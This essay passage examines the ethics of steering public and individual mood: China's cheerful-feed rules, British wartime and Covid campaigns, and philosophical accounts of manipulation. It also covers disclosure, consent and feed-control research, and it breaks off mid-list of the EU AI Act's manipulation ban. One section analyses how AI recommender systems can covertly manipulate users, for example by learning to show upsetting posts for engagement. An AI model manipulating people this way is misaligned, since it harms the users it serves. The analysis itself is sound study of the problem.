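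In a November 2025 speech to China's Politburo, summarised in CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi Jinping called for an online mindset that is confident, rational, calm and positive, and told officials to get better at using the internet to understand public sentiment. In *网络极端情绪表达和传播的文化差异*, the psychologists Lu, Wang and Chen (2024) propose research on how extreme emotions spread online, partly to give the government a scientific basis for regulating the public's state of mind.

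These two aims conflict, because deleting gloomy posts makes public feeling harder to read. Suppose 30 of 100 people feel gloomy about their prospects, and everyone would normally post once about how they feel. Then a campaign begins, 10 of the gloomy people stay silent, and platforms delete half of the other 20 gloomy posts. Officials who count the remaining posts will find that 10 of 80, or 12.5%, are gloomy, even though 30% of people still feel that way.

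No public evidence shows whether China's campaign changed how people feel. Facebook's 2012 experiment barely changed users' own words, but China's campaign lasted longer and affected writers as well as readers, so its effect could be larger. It could also make some people feel worse, such as unemployed graduates who see only success stories.

### Britain and the United Arab Emirates

In July 1940, with a German invasion expected, Britain's Ministry of Information ran a campaign called the Silent Column against rumours and defeatist talk. Courts were already punishing people for spreading "alarm and despondency". Newspapers and members of Parliament protested, and Churchill dropped the campaign within weeks. The ministry was also collecting daily reports on morale, so it had a rough version of the full steering loop, measuring the public mood as well as trying to change it.

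In March 2020 Britain's government considered making people more worried about Covid-19. Its behavioural science advisers wrote that complacent people needed to feel more personally threatened, and suggested "hard-hitting emotional messaging" along with advice on how to reduce the danger. Some psychologists later complained that frightening the public was unethical. Defenders replied that the threat was real and that people who underestimated it put others at risk. In official surveys, average anxiety rose from 3.0 out of 10 in late 2019 to 5.2 in late March 2020, but the virus and the lockdown would have frightened people anyway, so we can't tell from these figures how much the messaging added.

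The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for happiness in 2016, and Dubai asked people to rate public services by choosing a smiling, neutral or frowning face. Those ratings measure satisfaction with a service more than mood. They also give people only a limited way to complain in a country where criticising the state online can lead to prison.

### When people are complaining about the operator

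A cheerful feed on Pinterest may contain much the same posts as one that a government requires, but it is easier to escape. A Pinterest user who wants bad news can open another app. China's rules cover every recommendation service in the mainland, and although people can switch off recommendations, this doesn't bring back posts that platforms have deleted. Someone who writes a gloomy post on Pinterest risks having few readers, whereas Kuo reports that officials in the city of Zhengzhou investigated two account owners for making the city look bad.

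A government also has a conflict of interest that Pinterest mostly lacks. Few of the posts that Pinterest demotes are complaints about Pinterest, but posts about unemployment are evidence of how well a government is doing its job. Removing them to improve the public mood also stops people from telling each other how bad the problem is. Someone who can't find work and sees nobody else in the same position may conclude that it is their own fault.

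Private companies can have the same conflict. X, for example, could demote criticism of Musk by treating it as negativity. A huge platform is also hard to leave, because people would have to persuade their friends to leave too. Companies can be more secretive than governments: China's regulator announced its campaign, whereas the public learned about Facebook's tests from a leak.

Not every government that tries to lift the public mood silences its critics. In 1940 the British government tried to suppress gloom about its own performance through its Silent Column campaign, but newspapers could attack the campaign, and the government gave way. Chinese users can't campaign in the same way against the rules on negative emotions, because platforms can delete their objections as negative too.

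## What makes an influence on mood manipulative

Critics use the word "manipulation" for slow music in supermarkets, feeds that make people angry and censorship that keeps a country cheerful. Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuading people with reasons and forcing them, but disagree about how to define it. Most of their accounts are about decisions, so they need some adapting before they apply to moods.

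The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses an example to answer the defence that some influence is unavoidable. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, and takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones's push isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

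### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of technology, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The main argument for this view is that people who know about an influence can take it into account. If friends openly tempt you with a cocktail and you drink it, that was your decision. If they secretly arrange for you to keep seeing articles about the calories in alcohol, you may decide not to drink and later discover that your decision was part of their plan. You would probably feel manipulated even if you were better off.

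An influence can be hidden in this sense even when everyone can see or hear it. Smokers understand roughly why a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets. If alcohol companies had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink instead, the influence would be hidden, even though the packets would look the same. Similarly, music in a shop is a hidden influence if its purpose would surprise the customers who hear it.

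Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can also be open. One of his examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radical accounts she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her and believes that the ranking favours such posts. She still comes away from her feed resenting the media and the left more.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply to examples like this that if someone sees an influence and can't resist it, they are coerced, and if they could have resisted it, they were simply moved by bad reasons. This reply works better for decisions than for moods. Marianne did not decide to feel resentful, so it is odd to say that she accepted a bad reason, and nobody coerced her either.

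Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under this definition, a salesman who flatters a car buyer hasn't manipulated him if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman does the same thing to everyone else. A government that accepted the definition might teach people to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them.

### Influence that gives no reasons

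In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He argues that people usually know their own situation and tastes better than anyone trying to influence them. Someone who wanted to help them could inform them, so choosing to manipulate them suggests other interests. He thinks this objection to manipulation is strongest when the manipulator is selfish and bypasses people's judgement.

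The word "sufficiently" makes the definition hard to apply, because we have to know how much thought a decision deserves before we can tell whether anyone has been manipulative. Soft music beside a dessert trolley seems fine, but the same music in a room where people sign mortgages might not be. If we dropped the word, though, a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) offers a newer wording, in which manipulation "does not respect" the capacity for reflective choice, but we still have to decide what respect requires.

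Sunstein writes in a footnote that taking someone to lunch to cheer them up isn't manipulation if you aren't trying to influence their choices. By that rule, many people who set a mood aren't manipulating anyone. But he also lists Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotional posts among his examples of manipulation. Under the footnote's rule, the experiment would count only if Facebook was trying to influence what people did, such as how much they posted.

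Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, but does not care whether the chosen method shows them any reason for it. For example, a meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why a break would do them good. They are manipulative if the designers would have sent them regardless, to increase use of the app. This account covers both guilt trips and hidden tricks, and it depends only on what the influencer does.

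It also makes much ordinary selling manipulative, which Klenk accepts. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral word and thinks it is often permissible, for example when parents deal with small children. So in his sense of the word, showing that a shop manipulates its customers doesn't show that it has done anything wrong.

### Feelings that lead people astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, and desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move one of the levers away from its ideal setting.

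In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that she may lose her job in layoffs. When she and her partner Jack discuss whose family to visit over the holidays, he reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Jill's fear fits her situation at work but has nothing to do with the holidays. Jack is manipulating her, although he has said nothing false.

The main advantage of this account is that it doesn't make every appeal to feeling suspect. Describing a famine vividly so that someone gives it the weight it deserves is not manipulation, but using the same description to distract them from a question about missing charity funds would be.

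Noggle doubts that anyone can find an objective standard for which feelings fit a situation, so he uses the influencer's own view of what the other person should feel. On this view, an advertiser who sincerely thinks everybody should be thrilled by a new car is not manipulating anyone, and neither is an official who deletes gloomy posts because he sincerely believes citizens have no reason to be gloomy. Noggle replies that such people can still be wrong in other ways, and that a sincere racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to be one. That is reasonable as moral philosophy, but the account is hard to apply to a company or a government because outsiders can't check its sincerity.

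### Playing on weakness

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing people by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Anne Barnhill later added that manipulation typically works against the person's interests. Together these ideas explain why timing and targeting matter. A gambling app that offers free bets to everyone on Saturday is only advertising, but most people would call it manipulative if it waited to make the offer until a user seemed lonely and low.

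Sunstein objects that people can benefit from manipulation. For example, a salesman may manipulate you into buying a car that you end up enjoying. "Weakness" is also hard to define for mood, because almost everybody feels different after an hour of music, and calling that a weakness would mean that almost everybody has it. The idea of weakness is more useful when some people are much more susceptible than others and the operator knows who they are.

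### Why moods are difficult

Music affects people's mood without giving them reasons to feel differently. A café owner who plays cheerful songs wants customers to feel good and doesn't care whether the songs show them any reason to. Under Klenk's account, or a strict version of Sunstein's that drops the word "sufficiently", every café with a playlist is manipulative. A test based on deception is too narrow. Songs and lamps make no claims, so it would clear nearly everyone who sets a mood, including someone who keeps a crowd miserable.

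Noggle's account is hard to apply to moods because they need not be about anything. Othello's jealousy is mistaken because his wife is faithful, but a customer's contentment in a café isn't about anything it could get wrong. It can still mislead if the customer treats it as information about something else. Winkielman and colleagues found that a change in feeling too subtle to trace can be experienced as liking for a drink. If music cheers up a shopper who then concludes that the coat in the mirror must be a good one, the mood has misled them, even though there was nothing wrong with being cheerful.

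Whether a mood misleads people depends on what they use it for. Contentment can mislead someone comparing prices, but not someone eating soup. Asking whether a mood misleads is a stricter test than asking whether music gives reasons, and a café can pass it.

People also seek out moods for their own sake. Audiences pay to be frightened by films, and dancers want the music to carry them away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama may not be wrong, even if we call it manipulation.

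### Rooms and feeds that shape feelings over time

In another of Rudinow's examples, a man pretends to be suicidal to get a bed in a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The man changed what the officer believed but changed only the psychiatrist's situation. Philosophers often separate these two kinds of manipulation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has drawn a satisfactory line between them.

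Designing a space to affect mood can be manipulative, but it isn't always. Playing harsh music to clear a car park makes it a worse place to stand, and people respond sensibly by leaving. A shop that slows its music is trying to change how shoppers behave without giving them any new reason to.

In 2016, the philosopher Jan Slaby drew attention to surroundings that change people over time. He thought his colleagues focused too much on people who use things to manage their own feelings, such as someone who plays an instrument to feel better. He used the term "mind invasion" for the reverse, in which a workplace draws employees into the company's typical ways of feeling, sometimes contrary to what they cared about before.

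Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler applied similar ideas to the internet in 2019. They argued that people increasingly rely on it to manage their feelings, but no single person or organisation is responsible for its content or emotional effects. This makes people's emotional lives richer in some ways and more precarious in others.

These arguments matter for mood steering because accounts of manipulation usually focus on one manipulator and one act, but an office can become relentlessly upbeat without anyone planning it. Slaby's argument also weakens the common defence that users are happy with what they get. After years in the same office or on the same feed, people may approve of how they feel because their surroundings have changed their standards. But families, choirs and religions also shape feelings over many years, often for the better, so the concept of "mind invasion" needs a further test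 to separate harmful cases from ordinary upbringing.

### Can software manipulate without intending to?

On an engagement-ranked feed, nobody picks the posts that make a particular user angry. Micah Carroll, who also led the simulations of recommenders that shift users' tastes, examined such cases with other colleagues in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They distinguish four things people may mean when they call software manipulative:

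- Incentives: the software does better at its task if it changes people.
- Intent: it behaves as if it were planning to change them.
- Covertness: people don't know how it is trying to change them.
- Harm: the change leaves them worse off.

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For a feed, part of it might be:

posts shown → user's mood → replies → the software's score

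Because the software's choices affect mood and mood affects its score, the software may score higher by controlling mood. If posts barely affect mood, there is little to gain, but a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so. Mood probably links choices to outcomes in most engagement-ranked feeds, as it does when a restaurant chooses its music, so an incentive is a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation.

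*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The system does not have to be conscious. Software that showed a user upsetting posts now because upset users stay longer would meet the definition. If the software only predicted the next reply, it would not intend to anger anyone, even if its choices often did.

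Carroll and his colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change people intentionally and covertly. This definition doesn't require harm, so software that secretly cheered people up could count as manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good but imperfect sign of manipulation, because some manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, is done openly.

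Philosophers disagree about whether software without human intentions can manipulate. Some could say that manipulation requires no intention, but then snow would manipulate people into staying at home. Sunstein restricts the word to intentional influence partly to avoid such results. Others could say that manipulation always requires an intention, but this would reward companies for not finding out what their software does. Still others say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or does something "manipulation-like".

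It is better to ask how careful the people responsible were. Klenk's account allows this, and the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator may simply want a result and be reckless about how to get it. A company that rewards software for getting replies, and never checks how it gets them, fits that description. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that we can infer intention from a product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects are the more practical test, since few companies record an intention to upset their customers.

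Klenk also suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons. This argument still applies to software that picks songs only by predicting which ones people will skip, but no longer to language models, which can explain a delay to a tense passenger and say what to do about it.

Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts with the victim instead, and argues that people can be manipulated by technology that has no intentions if an injustice explains their behavior. This avoids guessing at a machine's state of mind, but we would have to agree on what is unjust before we could say who was manipulated.

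### What is different about groups

Sunstein thinks a person's consent can justify manipulation, as when an alcoholic asks his wife to use any trick that might help him stop drinking. The 100 passengers in a hall can't consent in the same way. If 60 of them vote for calming music, the vote may be a fair way to choose what everyone hears, just as colleagues might vote on the temperature, but it doesn't mean the other 40 have agreed to let someone calm them. Sunstein also argues that neither openness nor a democratic decision is enough to justify manipulation.

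The same influence can be manipulative for some members of a group and not for others. Sunstein notes that an advertising campaign may bypass some viewers' judgement but make others think. Similarly, slow music in a shop may manipulate a tired tourist who doesn't know why it is playing, but not a regular customer who does.

An operator can also mislead a group in a way that isn't possible with one person alone. People use each other's moods as evidence, and the operator can fake that evidence. Theatres in nineteenth-century Paris hired groups called claques to applaud and weep so that the rest of the audience would think a play was better than it was. A platform can mislead people in a similar way by showing only cheerful posts. Even if each post is sincere, so that checking them one by one would reveal nothing deceptive, readers will get a false idea of how everyone else feels.

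The victims are also often impossible to identify. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 shoppers normally buy wine, and slow music raises this to 330 without putting anyone off. The music caused 30 sales, but there is only a 9% chance that it swayed any given buyer. Sunstein says that manipulation often leaves people with a justified sense of betrayal, yet here each buyer would probably have bought the wine anyway. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum usefully propose judging the practice by what a reasonable person would expect it to do, instead of trying to prove each case.

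Harms too small to notice in any one person can still add up, either within one person's life or across many people, and the two cases are morally different. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of someone who keeps scrolling instead of doing the laundry. One evening hardly matters, but ten unwanted minutes a day come to about 61 hours a year. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain imperceptibly but together cause agony. He argued that each acts wrongly because of what they do together. Several apps that each slightly worsen the same person's day could be in a similar position.

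When a small harm is spread over many people, it matters whether they lose money or feel worse. Suppose a store chain plays slow music that leads each of ten million customers to spend 10 cents they would rather have kept. Each customer's loss is too small to notice, but the chain gains a million dollars, and a cashier who took the same amount from each customer would be a thief. Sunstein (2025) argues in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* that some manipulation is a form of theft, and the comparison fits this case well.

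It is hard to say who has suffered from a change in mood that nobody can detect and that doesn't build up. The case against the operator then depends on how it influenced people, unless some of them felt much worse than the rest.

### Five questions

Some philosophers no longer look for a single definition. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has typical features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, and that an influence can have more or fewer of them. Barnhill thinks that for practical purposes it is often better to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it is a problem. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), Sunstein recommends treating what manipulation is and when it is justified as separate questions.

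Five questions cover most of what the different accounts get right about mood:

1. Is it hidden? Would people be surprised to learn what the operator is doing to their mood, or why?
2. Does it mislead? Does the mood affect a decision it has no bearing on, or does the method give people a false picture of their situation?
3. Does it cost them? Does anyone end up worse off by their own standards while the operator gains?
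4. Is it hard to escape?
5. Is the operator careless? Has it failed to check for harm, or carried on after finding some?

The first two questions are about how the influence works, so it is manipulation only if the answer to at least one of them is yes. The other three are about how serious it is. A pleasant scent that nobody notices is hidden, but there is little reason to object to it if it changes no decisions and harms no one. Marianne's feed is manipulative if it makes her think worse of her opponents than the facts justify, even though it isn't hidden from her.

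| Case | Hidden? | Misleads? | Costs people? | Hard to escape? | Careless operator? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant plays music to make dinner pleasant | No | No | Rarely | No | Little to check | No |
| A shop plays slow music so that people stay and buy more | Partly | If it changes what they buy | A little, if they regret it | Usually not | Often, if it tracks only sales | Mildly, if it works |
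| A station plays music to drive away loiterers | Usually not | No | Yes, some lose a place to go | Yes, for anyone who needs the station | If it ignores where they go | No, but it may be unfair |
| A feed learns to show people what angers them | Mostly | Often | Yes, for some | Partly | Yes, once the company should have known | Yes |
| A state orders platforms to keep feeds cheerful | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it silences complaints | Yes, and it is also censorship |

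The answers for the restaurant depend on why it plays music. Diners expect music, and a pleasant evening is part of what they are paying for. But if the owner chose songs because they made people order a third bottle, the restaurant would belong in the second row.

Slow music in shops is the least certain case, because it may not work. The trial in 140 Dutch stores found no significant effect on sales. Noggle counts trying to lead someone astray as manipulation even if the attempt fails, while Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think it has to succeed. A shop could also argue that customers who stay longer find things they are glad to own. It could test this by asking customers a week later whether they regret what they bought, and comparing the answers for weeks with and without slow music.

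An influence on mood can be objectionable without being manipulative. When a station plays opera in an underpass to drive teenagers away, they usually understand that somebody wants them to leave, and the place really has become less pleasant for them. The objection is that a public place should be open to them too, or that a homeless person may have nowhere else to go. The charge of manipulation would be stronger if the operator hid the music's purpose by telling everyone it was a gift to passengers.

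The company behind the angry feed is careless if it keeps its formula after learning from its own data that people reply to what upsets them. The feed may also mislead users about how angry other people are, since a few furious strangers can look like half the country. Defenders can fairly answer that some anger is deserved, and that a feed isn't misleading people when it shows them a real injustice. The second question depends on whether the anger fits the facts, so a low-anger feed could be more manipulative than an angry one.

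The cheerful state feed fails on that point because it removes evidence of how other people are doing. Even if the state announces the policy, as China did, readers can't see which posts were removed. The state's role also counts against the feed. Sunstein points out that everyone expects an advertisement to sell something, whereas citizens of a democracy can expect their government to treat them as the people it answers to. A government that doesn't accept that idea still has to explain why people should be content with conditions they aren't allowed to describe.

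## Disclosure, consent and the chance to leave

An operator can try to make mood steering acceptable by telling people about it, asking their permission or letting them leave. Researchers have tested disclosure more than the other two, though seldom with music, scent or feeds.

### A reminder about the weather

The best-known evidence that disclosure works comes from two experiments that the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published in 1983 in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, an interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. She asked some in passing what the weather was like, told others that the research was about weather and mood, and didn't mention the weather to the rest. People who heard nothing about the weather were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days, but there was no such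 difference among those she had reminded of it.

Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, explain that people judge things partly by how they feel. Because people can't always tell what caused a mood, they can mistake gloom about the rain for dissatisfaction with their lives. Once they remember the rain, they stop treating the gloom as evidence about their lives.

In the other experiment, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their lives while sitting in a small soundproofed room. The researchers falsely told some of them that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed. Recalling a sad event lowered students' ratings of their lives, but not when they could blame the room for how they felt. So this kind of disclosure can stop people from relying on a mood even when it is false.

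In both experiments, the explanations made no difference to people in good moods. Schwarz and Clore first took this to mean that people look for the cause of a bad mood but accept a good mood without question, though they wrote in 2003 that later research had shown this interpretation to be wrong. Whatever the reason, if the same pattern holds in shops, a sign about the music would have little effect on customers whom the music has cheered up.

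Later studies cast doubt on the weather result. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) describes an analysis of 90,000 answers to an Australian survey, in which the weather had practically no effect on life satisfaction. A study of a million Americans found no effect either, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. The original effect was also implausibly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Other research puts the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed at about 1.5. The original study split 84 people across six conditions, with only about 14 in each, so chance could easily have exaggerated the difference.

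Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about mistaking the cause of a mood, and that the larger studies didn't measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the larger studies don't refute the theory. But if rain doesn't change people's answers, the reminder had no effect to cancel, and we can learn little about disclosure from the experiment.

Other tests of the theory have had mixed results. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* reports that people's satisfaction tends to follow their current feelings, as the theory predicts, but the study was correlational. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put people in good or bad moods and found little or no effect on how they described their work, health and personality.

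### Nudges that work in the open

A nudge influences people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them or altering prices much. The most studied kind is the default, the option people get if they do nothing.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested whether defaults still work when people know about them. Volunteers filled in an imaginary advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. The researchers had already ticked answers that favoured either comfort or a longer life. They told some people about this beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as feeding tubes.

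| Form | Comfort was the default | Longer life was the default | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, for people told between the two | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The warning removed a little under half of the effect. The last row is more troubling for anyone hoping to undo the influence afterwards. These people knew that others had received the opposite default, and they answered again on a blank form, yet their first answers still influenced their second ones. However, the choices were hypothetical and the volunteers were unusually well educated.

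*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). Two corrections for publication bias reduced the difference to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Some of the disclosures asked people to help the researchers, which may have raised the average. So disclosure probably doesn't weaken these nudges much, but there is no good reason to think it strengthens them.

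This evidence bears only indirectly on mood steering. Of the effects that Bruns and colleagues pooled, 88% involved defaults and only two came from real-world settings. People who learn about a default can untick the box, but learning why a song is playing doesn't stop them from hearing it.

### What disclosure can fix

These results matter for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. If a reminder cancels an influence, it depended on people not knowing about it. Secrecy is then much of what is wrong with it, and disclosure could fix that. If the influence survives disclosure, the operator has no excuse for secrecy, because disclosure barely weakens the influence. But disclosure then doesn't protect anybody either. A person who thinks a default pushes dying patients into painful treatment will still think so when the form discloses the default.

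An influence can still work after it is disclosed, either because people are happy to go along with it or because they can't resist it. The experiments on defaults don't clearly separate these two explanations. Asking people later whether they regret their choice would help distinguish them.

Disclosing an influence on mood might also change one of its effects and leave another alone. Suppose a shop puts up a sign saying "We play slow music so that you stay longer." Customers may still relax and walk slowly, but stop mistaking their relaxed mood for a liking for the coat they are trying on. In that case, the sign would have removed the misleading part of the music's influence.

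Bruns and colleagues point out that a disclosure can tell people that a nudge exists, what it is for, how it works or who is behind it. Everyone in a shop can hear that music is playing, so a useful sign has to give the music's purpose. Some laws already require operators to tell people about software that reads emotions, but customers who know that a camera estimates their mood still don't know what the shop does with the estimate.

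Testing such a sign properly would take a large trial with four groups: music only, sign only, both and neither. If the music improves mood by 0.2 standard deviations and the sign cancels this completely, researchers need about 800 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference the sign makes. If the sign only halves the music's effect, they need about 3,200 in each.

### Consent in shared rooms and networks

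A patient's consent can settle whether a surgeon operates on their knee, but nobody can consent to an office's lighting on behalf of everyone else who works there. Asking everyone rarely solves this. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of agreeing to a lighting scheme, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is 21%. With 100 people it is 0.6%. A rule requiring unanimous consent would therefore ban almost any change, leaving people who dislike the existing lights with lighting they never agreed to.

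Feeds have the same problem in a less visible form. If all 689,003 users in Facebook's 2012 experiment had volunteered, the friends whose posts Facebook withheld from them still wouldn't have agreed to anything. Devices at home can affect bystanders too. *Human-First, Please* (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2023) examines patents in which Amazon and Spotify describe profiling users' emotions to tailor services and advertisements. If a smart speaker did this, its owner might have accepted the terms, but guests would not have. Andrew McStay, who studies emotion-reading technology, argues in *New paper* that people should think about "our privacy" as well as "my privacy".

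Terms of service are the easiest form of consent to collect but the least informative. People can accept them without learning about any particular intervention, as the dispute over Facebook's experiment showed.

Opt-in consent is better where the operator can treat people separately, as with playlists on headphones or the order of posts in one person's feed. But the operator has to leave the consent box unticked. Defaults influence even choices about dying, so some people will accept a ticked box who would not have ticked it themselves.

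A vote suits settings that everyone has to share. Suppose five colleagues would like the music at volumes of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 out of 10. The average is 4, but the person who wants 8 can raise it to 4.4 by asking for 10. The median, or middle value, stays at 3 however much that person exaggerates. If everyone prefers volumes closer to their own ideal, nobody can get a better result by lying when the median is used. But the median doesn't reflect how much people mind, so the music would still play at 3 even if the colleague who asked for 2 gets migraines from anything louder.

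For such people, a separate space or time is more useful than a vote, because it doesn't require everyone to agree on one setting. Trains have quiet carriages, for example, and in 2018 the British supermarket chain Morrisons introduced a weekly "Quieter Hour", with the music off and the lights dimmed, mainly for autistic customers.

Consent is particularly doubtful at work, because refusing may annoy the boss. Even research on what employees want can have this problem. Wu and colleagues interviewed eight university groups about mood-aware workplaces, each group together, and three of them included PhD students and their supervisors, so some students may have held back.

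### What people say they accept

Surveys can show operators what is likely to offend people, but they can't replace consent. *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* (McStay, 2020) draws on a survey of about 2,000 British adults on emotion detection in settings such as shops and public places. About half were not comfortable with it in any form. Just under a third accepted it if the technology didn't identify them, and fewer than one in ten accepted it even if it did.

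A later British survey, from 2020, also found discomfort with emotion tracking, according to Technology and Society's *Hello Automated Empathy*. It covered political advertising on social media and sensors in advertisements, schools, workplaces and cars. *On manipulation by emotional AI* lists some of the technology's benefits, including personal coaching and better communication. Someone might welcome a coaching app but object to a camera in a shop, because they chose only the app.

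Developers often answer privacy concerns by saying that their systems don't identify anyone. That would satisfy the people who accept anonymous detection, but not the larger group who reject it altogether. An operator can also steer a crowd without identifying anyone in it. In *Tech firms want to detect your emotions and expressions*, McStay argues that the issue is human dignity and "what kind of environment we want to live in", but adds that there is nothing definitively wrong with technology that interacts with emotions.

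These surveys mostly asked about detecting feelings, not changing them. A fixed playlist detects nothing, so people would probably mind it less. Bruns and colleagues cite surveys in which solid majorities of Europeans and Americans supported nudges, and supported open nudges more than covert ones. So the public doesn't seem to object to all influence, and people care about openness even if it has little effect on whether a nudge works.

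### Leaving

A customer who dislikes a shop's music can usually go elsewhere, and the shop loses a sale. This gives the manager a reason to avoid music that people hate, but not music that they don't notice. The freedom to leave protects people only from influences they know about, and most of the shoppers in Milliman's supermarket couldn't say whether any music had been playing.

Shop staff can't leave as easily as customers can. A 24-song playlist, like those in the Swiss department stores, lasts less than an hour and a half. A customer might hear a third of it, while a cashier on an eight-hour shift hears all of it five or six times. An employee who finds the music unbearable would have to change jobs to escape it, so it makes sense to give staff more say over it than customers.

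Passengers can leave a station, but they would miss their train. Headphones block some of the music but do not help with lighting or cameras, and passengers wearing them may miss an announcement. Because few passengers have a good alternative, a station operator needs a better justification than a café owner for steering people's mood.

Leaving a dominant platform takes only a few taps, but it means losing contact with everyone who stays. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured this in 2023 with American college students. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but they would have paid about $28 for all students at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Many of them were using something they wished didn't exist. Staying on a platform is therefore poor evidence that people accept what it does to their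 mood.

### Controls over feeds

Users would need to leave less often if they could change how posts are ranked without losing touch with their friends. Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have designed, and on Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, people can choose a server whose rules they like. Researchers have also proposed that community juries make some of these decisions. Most large platforms offer fewer controls, such as a chronological feed and a button to mark posts as unwanted.

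Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a more detailed control for X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, such as caring, wealth and tradition. The user moves a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the software ranks posts by

score = w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + … + w₁₉ × v₁₉

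where each w is a slider setting and each v is the post's score for that value. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about a kidney donor that scores 6 for caring gets 6 points, and a post showing off a new car that scores 5 for wealth gets −2.5.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They always recognised a feed ranked by care for nature, but did no better than chance with one ranked by avoiding upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to adjust the values themselves. The more values they adjusted, the harder it became to recognise the resulting feed, up to a point. The order of their feeds had almost no relation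 to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order.

The sliders give users real influence over the order of posts, but only those that X's engagement ranking had already selected. They also control values rather than moods, so someone who asks for more caring may get a feed full of posts about sick children and feel worse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a platform or government could set the sliders for everyone, which would make them something like China's "positive energy" rules.

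Controls don't always do what users expect, and people who see no change after using one have little reason to use it again. The Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls in 2022 with more than 20,000 volunteers. The "Not interested" button prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and blocking a whole channel prevented about 43%.

Platforms publish few figures on how many people use these controls. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using the chronological feed, but they were paid volunteers, and switching feeds on X is unusually easy. Almost certainly, fewer people would use 19 sliders. If 5% of users opt out of a ranking that makes people angrier by 0.1 standard deviations, the average effect falls only to 0.095. The control could still be valuable if those 5% were the people the feed upsets most, but they may just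 be people who enjoy adjusting settings.

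## What the law forbids

Neither European nor American law forbids changing people's moods as such. Both restrict particular methods and harms, and European law also limits software that reads emotions. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to banning harmful mood steering, but it prohibits only systems that meet several conditions, and most mood-setting does not meet all of them.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

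Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, to public authorities as well as companies. It has four conditions:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
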